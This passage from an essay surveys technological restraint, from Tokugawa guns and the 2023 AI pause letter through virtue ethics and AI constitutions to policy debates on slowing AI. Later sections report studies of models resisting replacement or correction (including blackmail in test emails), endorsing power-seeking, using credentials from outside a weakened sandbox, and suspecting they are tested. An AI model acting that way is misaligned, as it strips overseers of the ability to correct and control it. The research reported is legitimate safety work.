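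Historians have since disputed much of this. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes villagers who kept many guns to protect their crops from wild animals. Feudal lords also kept guns in their armouries. Guns were strictly controlled, but there was no general ban, and the Japanese never gave them up altogether.

Peace may explain most of what did change in Japan's use of guns. After the shogunate crushed a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries, so its armies fought no major battles in which they could have chosen swords over guns. European states were often at war and had good reason to keep improving their guns. The shoguns also wanted to keep weapons from their rivals, which is different from restraining themselves.

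The shoguns still showed some restraint, because they could have built a much larger arsenal and decided not to. But they gave up little while no enemy threatened them, and Japan rearmed quickly once one did. Many other cases listed as restraint may have similar hidden causes. A government that cancels a weapon because of its cost may say it acted on principle, or may cite cost when it acted on principle, and only its private records could show the real reason.

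### The six-month pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable public language model, eight days earlier. The letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to check. The letter cited human cloning and heritable gene editing as technologies that society had already paused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

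The request was less precise than the Berg letter's. There was no agreed way to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thought the letter asked for too little and called in *Time* for an indefinite, worldwide halt. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and several colleagues objected that the letter focused on imagined futures and neglected the harm that AI companies were already doing.

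Others argued that a pause would backfire. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said it would simply benefit China. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in September 2023 that a pause would push work into countries with looser rules. Belrose also thought it would hold back safety research, because researchers learn most by experimenting on capable models. These objections have some force, but the one about safety research is weaker against a six-month pause, since researchers still understood very little about the models they already had.

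Critics also feared an "overhang". Chips and methods would keep improving during a pause, so progress might jump suddenly afterwards. If companies would otherwise double the computing power of their largest systems every six months, a six-month pause would end with only a doubling, but a two-year pause could end with a sixteenfold increase.

A temporary pause might also become permanent. Germany suspended some of its nuclear plants for three months after the Fukushima accident of 2011, then decided to close them all, and shut the last in April 2023. A pause on AI might last indefinitely if companies first had to prove their systems safe, because nobody knew how to do that. Some critics thought a lasting ban would eventually need a global police state like the one Bostrom had imagined. If the cost of training a dangerous system halved every year, a $1 billion system would cost about $1 million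 ten years later, and far more people could afford to break the ban. Supporters of a long pause could answer that the United States had almost stopped building nuclear plants for decades without becoming a police state, although a reactor is much harder to hide than a program.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Laboratories often left months between their largest training runs, so outsiders would have struggled to tell a six-month pause from an ordinary schedule. Musk set up a new AI company, xAI, in the same month he signed the letter.

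## Virtue ethics for technologists and for AI systems, 2016 to 2026

As Musk's example suggests, signing a letter does little to bind anyone. Virtue ethics is about this gap between what people endorse and what they do. It judges people mainly by settled character traits, such as honesty and courage, which they acquire through practice. In the decade after 2016, philosophers applied it to the people who build and use technology, and AI companies and researchers began to apply it to AI systems.

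### Vallor's case for character

Shannon Vallor, an American philosopher of technology, thinks technologies and social habits now change one another so quickly that nobody can clearly picture how people will live even a few decades from now. She calls this condition "acute technosocial opacity" in the introduction to *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), and thinks it means people can no longer rely on moral rules or calculations.

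Kant's test of a principle is whether a person could will that everyone act on it. To apply this test to a principle that allows people to record everything around them, Vallor argues, a person would need to know who would control the recordings, who could see them and what those people would do with them. Utilitarians, who choose whatever produces the greatest total happiness, would need to know the probabilities of effects that depend on other inventions and on how institutions respond. Vallor points out that John Stuart Mill, a founder of utilitarianism, relied on centuries of experience of what makes people happy, much of which may no longer apply.

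Vallor thinks virtues work better than rules because a patient or fair person can adapt to circumstances that no rule-maker foresaw. She compares the virtues to a blind man's cane, which helps him find his way along a street without showing him all of it.

But good judgement also requires some idea of consequences. If a Kantian cannot picture a world full of social robots, a wise person cannot either. Vallor can answer that wise people notice effects early and adjust, but this helps only if they are moving slowly enough to stop before the harm occurs. Her argument is therefore strongest for mistakes people can correct, and weaker for the irreversible ones that worried Jonas. In 2018 she accepted that there may be a limit to how fast moral habits can change and still be habits. If so, she argued, innovation should leave room for people to form them.

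Vallor draws on Aristotle, Confucian ethics and Buddhism because new technologies affect people everywhere, and no single culture's ethics will persuade them all. The three traditions disagree about what a good life is, so she looks for where they agree on how people become good. A review of *Technology and the Virtues* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists seven shared elements: habit, understanding one's relationships, examining oneself, choosing to improve, noticing what matters morally, judging well, and extending concern to the right beings. Vallor also uses the traditions to correct one another, since Confucians take family life more seriously than Aristotle did and Buddhists pay more attention to suffering.

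From this she derives twelve "technomoral" virtues. They are familiar traits that she has adapted to life with new technology. *Shannon Vallor's Technomoral Virtues*, a reader's summary, quotes most of her definitions, which come roughly to this:

| Virtue | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Honesty | Respecting the truth and knowing how to express it |
| Self-control | Choosing, and ideally wanting, what helps people flourish |
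| Humility | Recognising the limits of technical knowledge and control |
| Justice | Sharing the benefits and risks of technology fairly |
| Courage | Fearing and hoping intelligently |
| Empathy | Letting other people's feelings move one to help |
| Care | Meeting other people's needs personally |
| Civility | Deliberating and cooperating with fellow citizens, including globally |
| Flexibility | Adjusting to new and unstable conditions |
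| Perspective | Seeing a moral question as part of a larger whole |
| Magnanimity | Showing moral ambition and rising above petty quarrels |
| Technomoral wisdom | Practising the other eleven together |

The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that an Aristotelian might call flexibility and perspective, which Vallor lists as separate virtues, features of every virtue. It also finds her list abstract. Vallor herself says people have never been less certain what honesty looks like, which makes it hard for engineers to know whether they have it.

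### Self-control and humility

Vallor defines self-control as an exemplary ability to choose, "and ideally to desire for their own sake", the things that most help people flourish, now and in the future. This covers both continence, which requires only the right choice, and temperance, which also requires the right desire. The definition is much wider than Aristotle's temperance because it applies to anything technology offers.

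Technology can make self-control harder to acquire. A Stanford CIS post (2021) that draws on Vallor's book observes that technology firms have long aimed to show people "what users want most", and that most online services are full of tempting lists and celebrity news. Someone trying to stop watching videos at midnight is competing with engineers whose job is to keep her watching. The engineers need self-control too, for example to leave out the feature that starts the next video automatically. They would also have to govern the desire to pursue an idea because it is, in Oppenheimer's phrase, "technically sweet".

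For Vallor, humility means recognising the real limits of technical knowledge and ability, keeping a sense of wonder at the universe's power to surprise us, and giving up the blind faith that new technologies must lead to mastery. A passage in Goodreads' *Technology and the Virtues Quotes* calls this faith a "modern illusion" that people can no longer safely hold. Antibiotics are a good example. They worked so well that doctors and farmers used them freely, and resistant bacteria spread as a result.

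A humble engineer would probably test a product on a small scale and make sure she could withdraw it. But humility also counts against confident predictions of disaster, and it does not set a level of risk at which she should stop. Vallor does not want people to give up technology in general, and says that humanity without it is "not even a meaningful" proposition. She asks which technologies to create, for whose benefit and to what ends.

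Vallor acknowledges what she calls a bootstrapping problem. People need technomoral wisdom to see how badly they lack it, and they have to act soon. She proposes starting with education, then designing technologies that encourage better habits, which would help people design better technologies. Wellesley College's *An Exploration of the Technomoral Virtues* shows the first step on a small scale, in a course where students of technology study the twelve virtues before they turn to particular systems. This approach is sensible but slow, which is a problem because Vallor's argument starts from the speed of technological change.

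### Changing moral psychology by biology

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu doubt that education will be enough. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they argue that human moral psychology evolved in small societies, where everyone knew everyone else and tools affected only what was nearby. People therefore care much more about those close to them and the near future than about strangers and later generations. Bergson and Guardini also thought that power had outgrown character, but Persson and Savulescu propose to close the gap with drugs, genetic changes or other biological means, which they call moral bioenhancement.

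Persson and Savulescu's argument depends on the claim that great harm is easier to do than equally great good. They compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards to stand but falls if someone removes one. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Colonists spread smallpox with infected blankets, but eradicating the disease, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, took a ten-year campaign that reached every country.

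The extreme case is what they call Ultimate Harm, which would make worthwhile life on the planet impossible forever. Nobody could do an equally great good, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever. They speculate that technological progress has been for the worse overall since such harm became possible, around the middle of the twentieth century, and will remain so until people can handle it responsibly.

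They still do not ask scientists to stop, because finding a biological remedy requires more science. In effect, they are betting that researchers will learn to improve people's morals before somebody uses the dangerous inventions made in the meantime.

The philosopher John Harris argued in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that moral enhancement must consist largely of better thinking. He also feared that biological methods would take away people's freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu replied that treated people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do now, and that finding cruelty unthinkable does not make those people less free. This is a good reply if the treatment works by making people respond to reasons.

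It does not cover the God Machine, a more drastic device that Persson and Savulescu imagined. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents any decision to do something atrocious. They defend the loss of freedom by pointing to the victims the machine would save. But the machine, like Bostrom's surveillance, would replace restraint with prevention.

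It is also unclear which traits a treatment should strengthen. Persson and Savulescu name altruism and a sense of justice. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* (Kudlek, 2022) reviews the objection that suicide bombers can be altruistic too, since they give their lives for a cause. Bergson would have called theirs a closed morality. Kudlek also describes a more careful proposal to improve people's ability to tell when empathy is appropriate and when to suppress it. That ability is close to what Vallor calls wisdom, and nobody knows how to produce it with a drug.

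Another difficulty is that the most dangerous people might refuse the treatment. Suppose a million people each have a one in a million chance of causing a global catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 63 per cent. If a perfect treatment reached 99 per cent of them at random, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent. If the few dangerous people were the ones who refused it, the chance would stay at 63 per cent. This is a reason to make the treatment compulsory, a proposal that *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* examines. Compulsion would need a government that people could trust to decide what counts as moral.

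### Character under pressure

The remedies proposed by Vallor and by Persson and Savulescu both assume that people who have a good trait will act on it in most situations. Some psychologists and philosophers doubt this. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students, one at a time, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who believed they had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who believed they were late. Some of the students were on their way to give a talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used such experiments to argue that few people, if any, have the broad, stable traits that virtue ethics describes.

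The experiment involved only 40 students, and one afternoon shows little about a person's lifelong character. Aristotle never said that virtue was common. But the finding about hurry matters for technology, because engineers racing a rival to a launch date are nearly always running late. A careful engineer may overlook a warning in the last week that she would have pursued in a quieter month.

People who know this about themselves can choose their situations, as Ulysses did. Someone can leave her phone in another room, and a company can let safety reviewers finish before it announces a date. Such arrangements help people of ordinary character behave well, so part of what looks like virtue in an organisation may be good scheduling. A biological treatment might produce steadier traits, but a more altruistic theology student could still fail to help someone when in a hurry.

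Competition is a harder problem because it can defeat even a stable virtue. In the earlier example of the two garden shops, each owner did one point better by selling the harmful weedkiller, whatever the other did. If harming the stream troubles the chemist enough to take away two points, selling leaves her one point worse off whatever her rival does, so her virtue has removed the dilemma for her. If her rival has the same conscience, both shops hold back and the stream stays clean. If he doesn't, he takes her customers and may own both shops in a few years. Kudlek reports the same worry about moral bioenhancement, that the vicious would exploit the virtuous and that enhanced societies could fall prey to unenhanced ones.

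Vallor largely accepts the point. In a 2022 interview with the Carnegie Council, she said that an ethics of individual character "doesn't cut it" for problems that affect the whole planet, and that people also need an ethics of collective decisions, which they don't yet have. She has also said she is unsure whether an organisation can have a virtue of its own. The shared global ethic she hopes for in her book would help, but a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls agreement on the virtues too remote to plan for. Christians, Muslims, liberals and Marxists have each tried for generations to unite the world around shared principles, and none has succeeded.

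In her introduction, Vallor mentions that female chimpanzees sometimes stop fights by repeatedly taking the stones out of an aggressive male's hand. This works whatever the male's character, though the females need some courage. Laws on dangerous technology similarly depend on virtue, since someone has to propose them, vote for them and enforce them against powerful companies.

### Restraint in adopting AI

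Most companies will never build a powerful AI system, but nearly all have to decide how far to use one. In *Not All That Can Be Automated Should Be Automated* (2025), the management researcher Frimpong applies virtue ethics to this decision. Frimpong cites the Greek virtue of temperance in support of "Strategic Minimalism", which means automating only where it serves a clear purpose and keeping human judgement where decisions involve conflicting values.

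Frimpong's framework compares organisations by how much they automate and how much human judgement they keep. At its best, restraint means using AI in proportion to the task, to support people's judgement. Automation excess means delegating so much to opaque systems that nobody is accountable. Frimpong describes a third pattern, "performative minimalism", in which an organisation makes a show of restraint without thinking it through. For example, a hospital might announce that doctors approve every diagnosis its software makes, but give them ten seconds to review each one.

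Frimpong predicts that in high-stakes work, restrained designs will earn more trust than unrestrained ones with equally accurate models, and that staff will have to refer fewer problems upwards. The paper contains no data, so these are hypotheses. If they are right, restraint is profitable, and competing firms will adopt it without any special virtue. Restraint is harder to justify when it loses a company money, and the framework gives managers little to say to shareholders in those cases.

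### Restraint in rules for AI systems

If an AI system can act for hours without supervision, its own dispositions matter as well as its makers'. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its AI model Claude, describes the character the company wants Claude to have. It generally favours good judgement over strict rules, for a reason much like Vallor's: rules often fail to anticipate the situations that come up.

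The constitution treats restraint with power as a virtue. Askell and colleagues want Claude to use the power it has with restraint, refuse power it shouldn't be given, be wary of how power distorts judgement, and cooperate with people who oversee its power or take it away. They note that people who seize power illegitimately have usually needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials. Since AI could replace these helpers, Askell and colleagues want Claude to refuse to take part, as a conscientious soldier might.

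Anthropic does not rely on these virtues alone. For now, the constitution gives very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, generally above Claude's other ethical judgements. Claude may object openly and decline to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or escape to get its way. This is because training is imperfect, so a model might have bad values without knowing it. Accepting oversight for this reason is a form of humility in Vallor's sense, and it resembles a new surgeon accepting supervision because her patients cannot yet tell whether she is excellent.

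Microsoft puts more weight on control. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes a draft code that the company published in September for its own models. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. For example, an agent that needs a file it has no permission to open should report that it could not finish. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

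The rule about failing is useful because it is definite. Most software agents learn to complete tasks, and an agent that is very good at getting around obstacles may treat a safeguard as another obstacle. However, following the rule will leave some harmless tasks unfinished. A written rule is also evidence only of what a company wants, and experiments are needed to find out whether a model acquires the disposition.

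### An experiment with Aristotelian AI

In 2026 three researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst reported that training an AI to be virtuous could make it more dangerous. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, used a method called Constitutional AI. A model answers a question, a second model criticises and rewrites the answer according to a list of principles, and the researchers train the first model on the rewritten answers. They used three lists:

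| Constitution | Basis | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* | The assistant's good is its own excellent use of reason |
| Subordinate | Aristotle's account of the "natural slave" in his *Politics* | The assistant serves ends that humans set |
| Generic | Earlier rules for helpful and harmless assistants | The assistant helps people and avoids harm |

Del Pinal and colleagues first trained a small model, Mistral-7B, then repeated the main comparisons with two larger ones. They measured ordinary safety by asking for help with things like weapons, harassment and crime. To measure what they call existential risk, they asked the small models whether they would endorse 779 statements about matters such as power, self-improvement and human oversight. They also put the larger models into simulated jobs. In 50 scenarios, someone pressed the model over several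 turns to give up a power or freedom. In 240 others, the model read in staff emails that its employer planned, for example, to replace it or restrict its tools.

The Virtuous models endorsed more of the risky statements than the others did, and they resisted more than the Subordinate models in the simulated jobs. Further training on the Virtuous constitution made a Generic model riskier by this measure. The Subordinate models were the least risky but the most willing to help with harmful requests, which the Virtuous models handled well. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off, because a model with its own standards refuses bad orders but may also refuse correction, while an obedient one accepts both. They think the trade-off also matters for AI welfare, because an agent that can flourish would need some freedom to pursue its own projects.

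They argue that if a virtuous AI were powerful enough, whether people went on flourishing "would not be entirely up to us", though they do not predict that such an AI would attack people.

The pattern appeared even in models trained only on ordinary safety questions, so the models were not simply repeating answers about shutdown. But the scoring counts some quite mild behaviour as risky. Given the statement that medical professionals usually know best about medical matters, a Virtuous model answered that their views deserve consideration but that truth matters more than authority, and the judge marked this as risky. In the email scenarios, the scoring counted both asking the employer to reconsider and blackmail as acting against the decision, although Anthropic's constitution would allow the request and forbid the blackmail.

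A more basic problem is that none of the Virtuous constitution's ten articles mentions temperance or humility, although Del Pinal and colleagues say that temperance is among the virtues that should guide the agent. The closest are an article on giving help that is "neither domineering nor passive" and one on admitting uncertainty. Under other articles, the assistant should judge every instruction, resist the influence of reward signals and refuse its own degradation. The Subordinate constitution does name temperance, among the habits that the assistant should practise under human supervision.

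The researchers checked their lists by asking two AI models how well each one reflected Aristotle's virtue ethics. The Virtuous list scored 8 and 7.5 out of 10. This check would reveal a list that was not Aristotelian, but not necessarily one that omitted a virtue.

Adding temperance in Aristotle's sense might not have changed much, since he confined it to bodily pleasures and a language model has none. The relevant virtues are Vallor's humility, or the clemency Seneca wanted in a ruler whom nobody could stop. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model trained to value its own judgement and dignity will defend them, but much weaker evidence about a model that also learns to distrust its judgement when it has power.

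Del Pinal and colleagues would probably reply that such a model is just the Subordinate model again, since they argue that any ideal which gives less weight to self-confidence, self-improvement and the right to demand reasons points towards subordination. But their Subordinate constitution requires the assistant both to accept human control and to treat the user as the authority on what to do, and only the second requirement makes the assistant easy for a criminal to misuse. A model could refuse to help build a weapon and still let its developers switch it off. Anthropic and Microsoft want roughly this combination, but the researchers did not train a model on it.

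A companion study suggests that such combinations are worth testing carefully, because a model may learn more than its trainers meant to teach. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on answers to one kind of safety question, such as questions about harassment, rewritten to reflect one moral theory. The models became safer on other kinds of question too, and tended to endorse that theory's wider beliefs. If this holds for larger models, a few hundred answers could also affect whether a model accepts supervision, with answers about dignity teaching it to resist and answers about humility teaching it to accept.

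### Files outside the sandbox

What models say they would do is less informative than what they do when a safeguard is weak. One such test places a model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that the testers have deliberately weakened. The model can finish its task more easily if it uses files or credentials, such as passwords, from outside. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives these results for three Claude models:

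| Model | Share of scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The large fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent shows that a more capable model need not be less restrained. The remaining rate still matters for a system that runs many times. If a model had an independent 3.1 per cent chance of using each opportunity, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of using at least one out of 100. Real sandboxes should offer far fewer opportunities than this one did.

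The models' reasons for holding back are harder to determine. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Glaucon raised the same difficulty with the ring of Gyges. Opus 5.5 held back almost as often, apparently with less suspicion, so suspicion probably doesn't fully explain the restraint.

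## The debate over slowing AI in 2025 and 2026

If researchers cannot tell why a model holds back, they could build more powerful models more slowly to give themselves time to find out. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went much further and called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Some other writers looked for a policy between a ban and a race, and others argued that too many people would die if AI were delayed.

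### Carlsmith on capability restraint

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, defends a position between the two. He is a philosopher who works at Anthropic and helped write Claude's constitution, though he speaks only for himself in the essay. He argues that people who build advanced AI need to be able to make new systems safe, judge how dangerous they are, and steer or hold back development when safety requires it. He calls the third ability capability restraint.

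Carlsmith argues that making each generation of AI safe takes time, and that developers who start on the next generation too soon may lose control of it. AI systems could do much of the safety research, but even they would need some time. In his view, someone who admits that humanity might survive only by slowing down, yet refuses to prepare for that, is in effect planning to die if it turns out to be true. He wants people to develop the ability to slow down so that they can use it if the evidence gets worse, but he does not conclude that everyone should stop now.

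A single company or country can restrain itself in two ways without anyone else's agreement. It can "burn a lead", which means using the time it is ahead to work on safety. A company eight months ahead of its rivals could spend six of those months on testing and still be in front. Or it can drop out and accept that it will fall behind, perhaps because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity even if somebody else will. But a lead provides only as much time as it lasts, and companies that race to get one leave everybody with less time. Dropping out doesn't stop the companies that remain, although the one that leaves can still publish safety research for them to use.

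Collective restraint applies to rivals too. Carlsmith is still fairly pessimistic about it within one country, though less so than about restraint between countries, because governments routinely get competitors to do what none would do alone. He thinks companies whose products might kill everyone should have to prove they are safe at least as rigorously as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. There is no government above countries to make such a rule, and he considers restraint between them the hardest case.

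### Halting development and approving further steps

Carlsmith calls halting AI development "red-lighting" and approving a further step "green-lighting." Much of the debate concerns only the halt, but he thinks a workable system also needs a way to end one. He would rather have a decision at each new level of capability than one long pause followed by a return to the race. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 did something similar when they matched precautions to the risk of each experiment.

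Approval is easy to picture inside one country. A company writes a safety case, a documented argument that its next system will be safe, and a government examiner checks it and keeps the company's secrets. But if the United States and China agreed to a joint examiner, American officials would have to show their most valuable methods to a body with Chinese staff, and would expect the methods to reach Beijing at once. If China had a secret project, the leak would speed it up and shorten the time that the agreement could safely last. The two countries could instead share everything from the start, but the leading country would then give up its advantage.

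Some people prefer a simple halt partly because it avoids this problem. Carlsmith doubts that governments could maintain a halt for decades, and thinks they are less likely to join an agreement with no way out. He also warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety before lifting a halt, because the world faces other dangers while it waits.

### A race between two countries

Carlsmith thinks the AI race, which people often describe as a prisoner's dilemma, may be closer to a stag hunt, where the best reply to restraint is restraint. He imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. From one country's point of view, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if it builds first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If people survive a race, the winner shapes the world order, but if neither country rushes, the order is a mixture of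 what the two would want.

Let extinction be worth 0, the country's own world order 1, and the mixed order *m*. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 and holding back is worth 0.9 × *m*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *m* exceeds 5/9, or about 56 per cent of the value of the country's own order. In a true prisoner's dilemma, rushing would be better even if the rival held back.

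In the table, the country's own order is worth 100, the rival's 20 and the mixed order 60. If both rush, the table assumes that each is equally likely to finish first and includes only the winner's risk.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 54 | 8 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 29 |

The country does best by matching its rival's choice, so this is a stag hunt. Compared with rushing, holding back gains only 4 points if the rival also holds back and loses 21 if the rival rushes, so the country should hold back only if it is more than 84 per cent sure that its rival will too.

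The result depends heavily on how much each side fears the other. If the value of the mixed order is halfway between the values of the two countries' own orders, it passes the 5/9 mark only when a country values its rival's order at more than a ninth of its own. A government that thinks life under its rival would be no better than extinction therefore faces a prisoner's dilemma again. The result also depends on how much safer slowing down makes AI. If it cut the risk only to 40 per cent, the mixed order would have to be worth more than five sixths of the country's own.

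The situation could also favour restraint more than a stag hunt does. Suppose that two rushed projects can fail independently, so humanity survives only if both turn out safe, which has a 20 per cent chance. If the country values the rival's order at 60 and the mixed order at 80, joining the rush is worth 16 and staying out is worth 24. The country should therefore hold back whatever its rival does.

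All of this assumes leaders believe in the danger. Carlsmith points out that a leader who doesn't will rush regardless of what others do, and will see nothing to gain from an agreement. Each side may also believe its own AI would be safer than the other's.

### How restraint could do harm

Today's most advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and large data centres that are hard to hide, so inspectors have something to check. Algorithmic progress is harder to inspect because a small team can work on it in secret. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a leader who had paused in a little over two years. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half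 years. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead, the project with a tenth would need only about 15 months.

A pause would probably slow this progress, since researchers need computing power for their experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could probably hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, and that these would be the most useful years for safety research. He is much less confident that countries could hold it back for decades.

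Catching every secret project would require watching researchers all over the world, and he finds that surveillance "extremely scary in itself". It is part of his largest worry, that restraint will concentrate power. An aviation regulator can certify aircraft without building any, but no neutral body has authority over the United States and China. Governments might therefore merge their work into one giant project, or one country might use its military strength to make the others stop. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a coalition of democracies that would block its rivals' access to chips while offering benefits to those who joined. Such a coalition could enforce safety rules but could also abuse its position.

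Restraint might also help dictatorships. If democracies are ahead, they could lose their lead by regulating themselves while others do not, by giving others time to catch up, or by sharing secrets under an agreement. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. But he accepts that an unrestrained race can also concentrate power.

These harms come mostly from the strictest kinds of international restraint. A company that drops out gains no power over anyone, and a national regulator gains little power that governments do not already have. Restraint of these kinds is the easiest to trust, but also the easiest to get round, because it cannot stop a foreign rival.

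Carlsmith still thinks capability restraint is worth serious effort, but he rejects the view that people should give up on making AI safe and work only for a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time during a ban to make some humans smart enough to solve the safety problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it means changing living brains, which is probably longer than any halt would last.

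### Promising not to use an advantage

A country that keeps its lead may still frighten its rivals into attacking it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what the United States could do about this, focusing on restraint in use. It is not at all clear that AI could enable the United States to overcome every other state, including those with nuclear weapons, but a government that feared this might start a war to prevent it. The United States would then be safer if it could convince other states that it would not threaten their survival.

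The difficulty is that a country planning to dominate the world would promise the same thing. Students of international relations look for promises that cost something, since a cost can separate honest states from dishonest ones. Patell and Guest examine four kinds:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation | A dominant state may no longer need a good reputation |
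| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a base abroad | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Valuable assets left with a third party | The assets may be worth less than world domination |

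Sunk costs usually make a promise credible because only a sincere party would accept them. In this case, an aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war, because it hopes to rule everyone afterwards, so it would accept the costs at least as readily. A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but in the paper's model it must be at least as large as an aggressive state's gain from domination. AI might also make a country so rich that a penalty that looks enormous today would hardly matter to it.

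Even a sincere promise may not last, because a new president may take office or power may change the one who made it. Patell and Guest model this with a probability *p* that a restrained government later becomes aggressive. If the rival would lose *c* in a preventive war and *V* by being overrun, it will keep the peace only while *pV* is no greater than *c*. If being overrun would be ten times as bad as the war, a chance of just over 10 per cent makes attacking look worthwhile. But the United States need not remove all doubt to keep the peace. Rivals will also be unsure whether such an advantage is possible and whether the United States would get it, which lowers *p* further.

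Some of the proposed measures could begin soon. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could exert more control over covert action and decisions to use force. None of these measures would be enough alone, and some could backfire. For example, new rules for AI weapons might suggest that such weapons are close.

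Their stronger measures are much more speculative. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host country could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy strikes. Or it could set up its military data centres to shut down if it struck first, which is close to Seneca's wish that human anger would break along with its weapon.

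These measures would have serious drawbacks. The United States would give up some control over its own defence, and a false alarm or a clever enemy could disable its defences when it had done nothing wrong. Rivals would want to inspect its AI systems and search for hidden ones, which would put its secrets at risk. AI that refused to help with any research of possible military use would also refuse a lot of useful science. A badly written commitment would be hard to correct if every future system had to inherit it. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the stronger measures today, and do not claim that it should. Avoiding such an advantage in the first place might require less sacrifice, but they only mention this option and leave it aside.

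### Leo XIV on disarming AI

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) treats the race as a moral and spiritual problem. The encyclical, a papal teaching letter, is addressed to Catholics, other Christians and everyone of good will. It contrasts two building projects from the Bible. The people of Babel, with one language and one plan, build a tower to make a name for themselves and end up scattered. Nehemiah rebuilds the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family its own section. Leo XIV says the choice is between these two ways of building, not between accepting technology and refusing it.

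Leo XIV takes his diagnosis from *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. Francis had criticised the technocratic paradigm, the habit of letting efficiency, control and profit decide everything, which leads people to treat nature as material to exploit and one another as parts of a machine. Leo thinks AI is spreading this habit faster. He also repeats a sentence by Romano Guardini that Francis had quoted: "Contemporary man has not been trained to use power well."

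Guardini hoped for a new kind of person who could control his own power. Leo XIV also wants people to change, but he asks much more of institutions, including strong laws, independent oversight and clear responsibility at every stage from design to use. He notes that private companies, often richer and more capable than governments, now control most of the technology. His attention to institutions partly answers the objection that even a saintly director could not control a corporation through self-discipline alone.

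Leo XIV argues that "a slower pace in adopting AI" is at times a form of care for the human family. He does not propose a moratorium on research, but he does call for politics that can slow things down when everything is speeding up, because laws and public understanding develop more slowly than machines. He also thinks giving AI good values is not enough if a few people choose those values for everyone.

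His most striking proposal is to "disarm" AI, by which he means freeing it from military and commercial competition for ever more powerful algorithms and larger collections of data. Disarming also means denying that technical power gives anyone the right to govern, and opening the technology to public debate and to many cultures. These aims can conflict. If AI belongs to many people instead of a few companies, more people have to agree before anyone can slow it down, and Bill Joy had worried about this kind of spread. Carlsmith sees the opposite danger, that an effective agreement to slow down will leave fewer people in control of the technology. The encyclical does not explain how to end the race without creating a monopoly.

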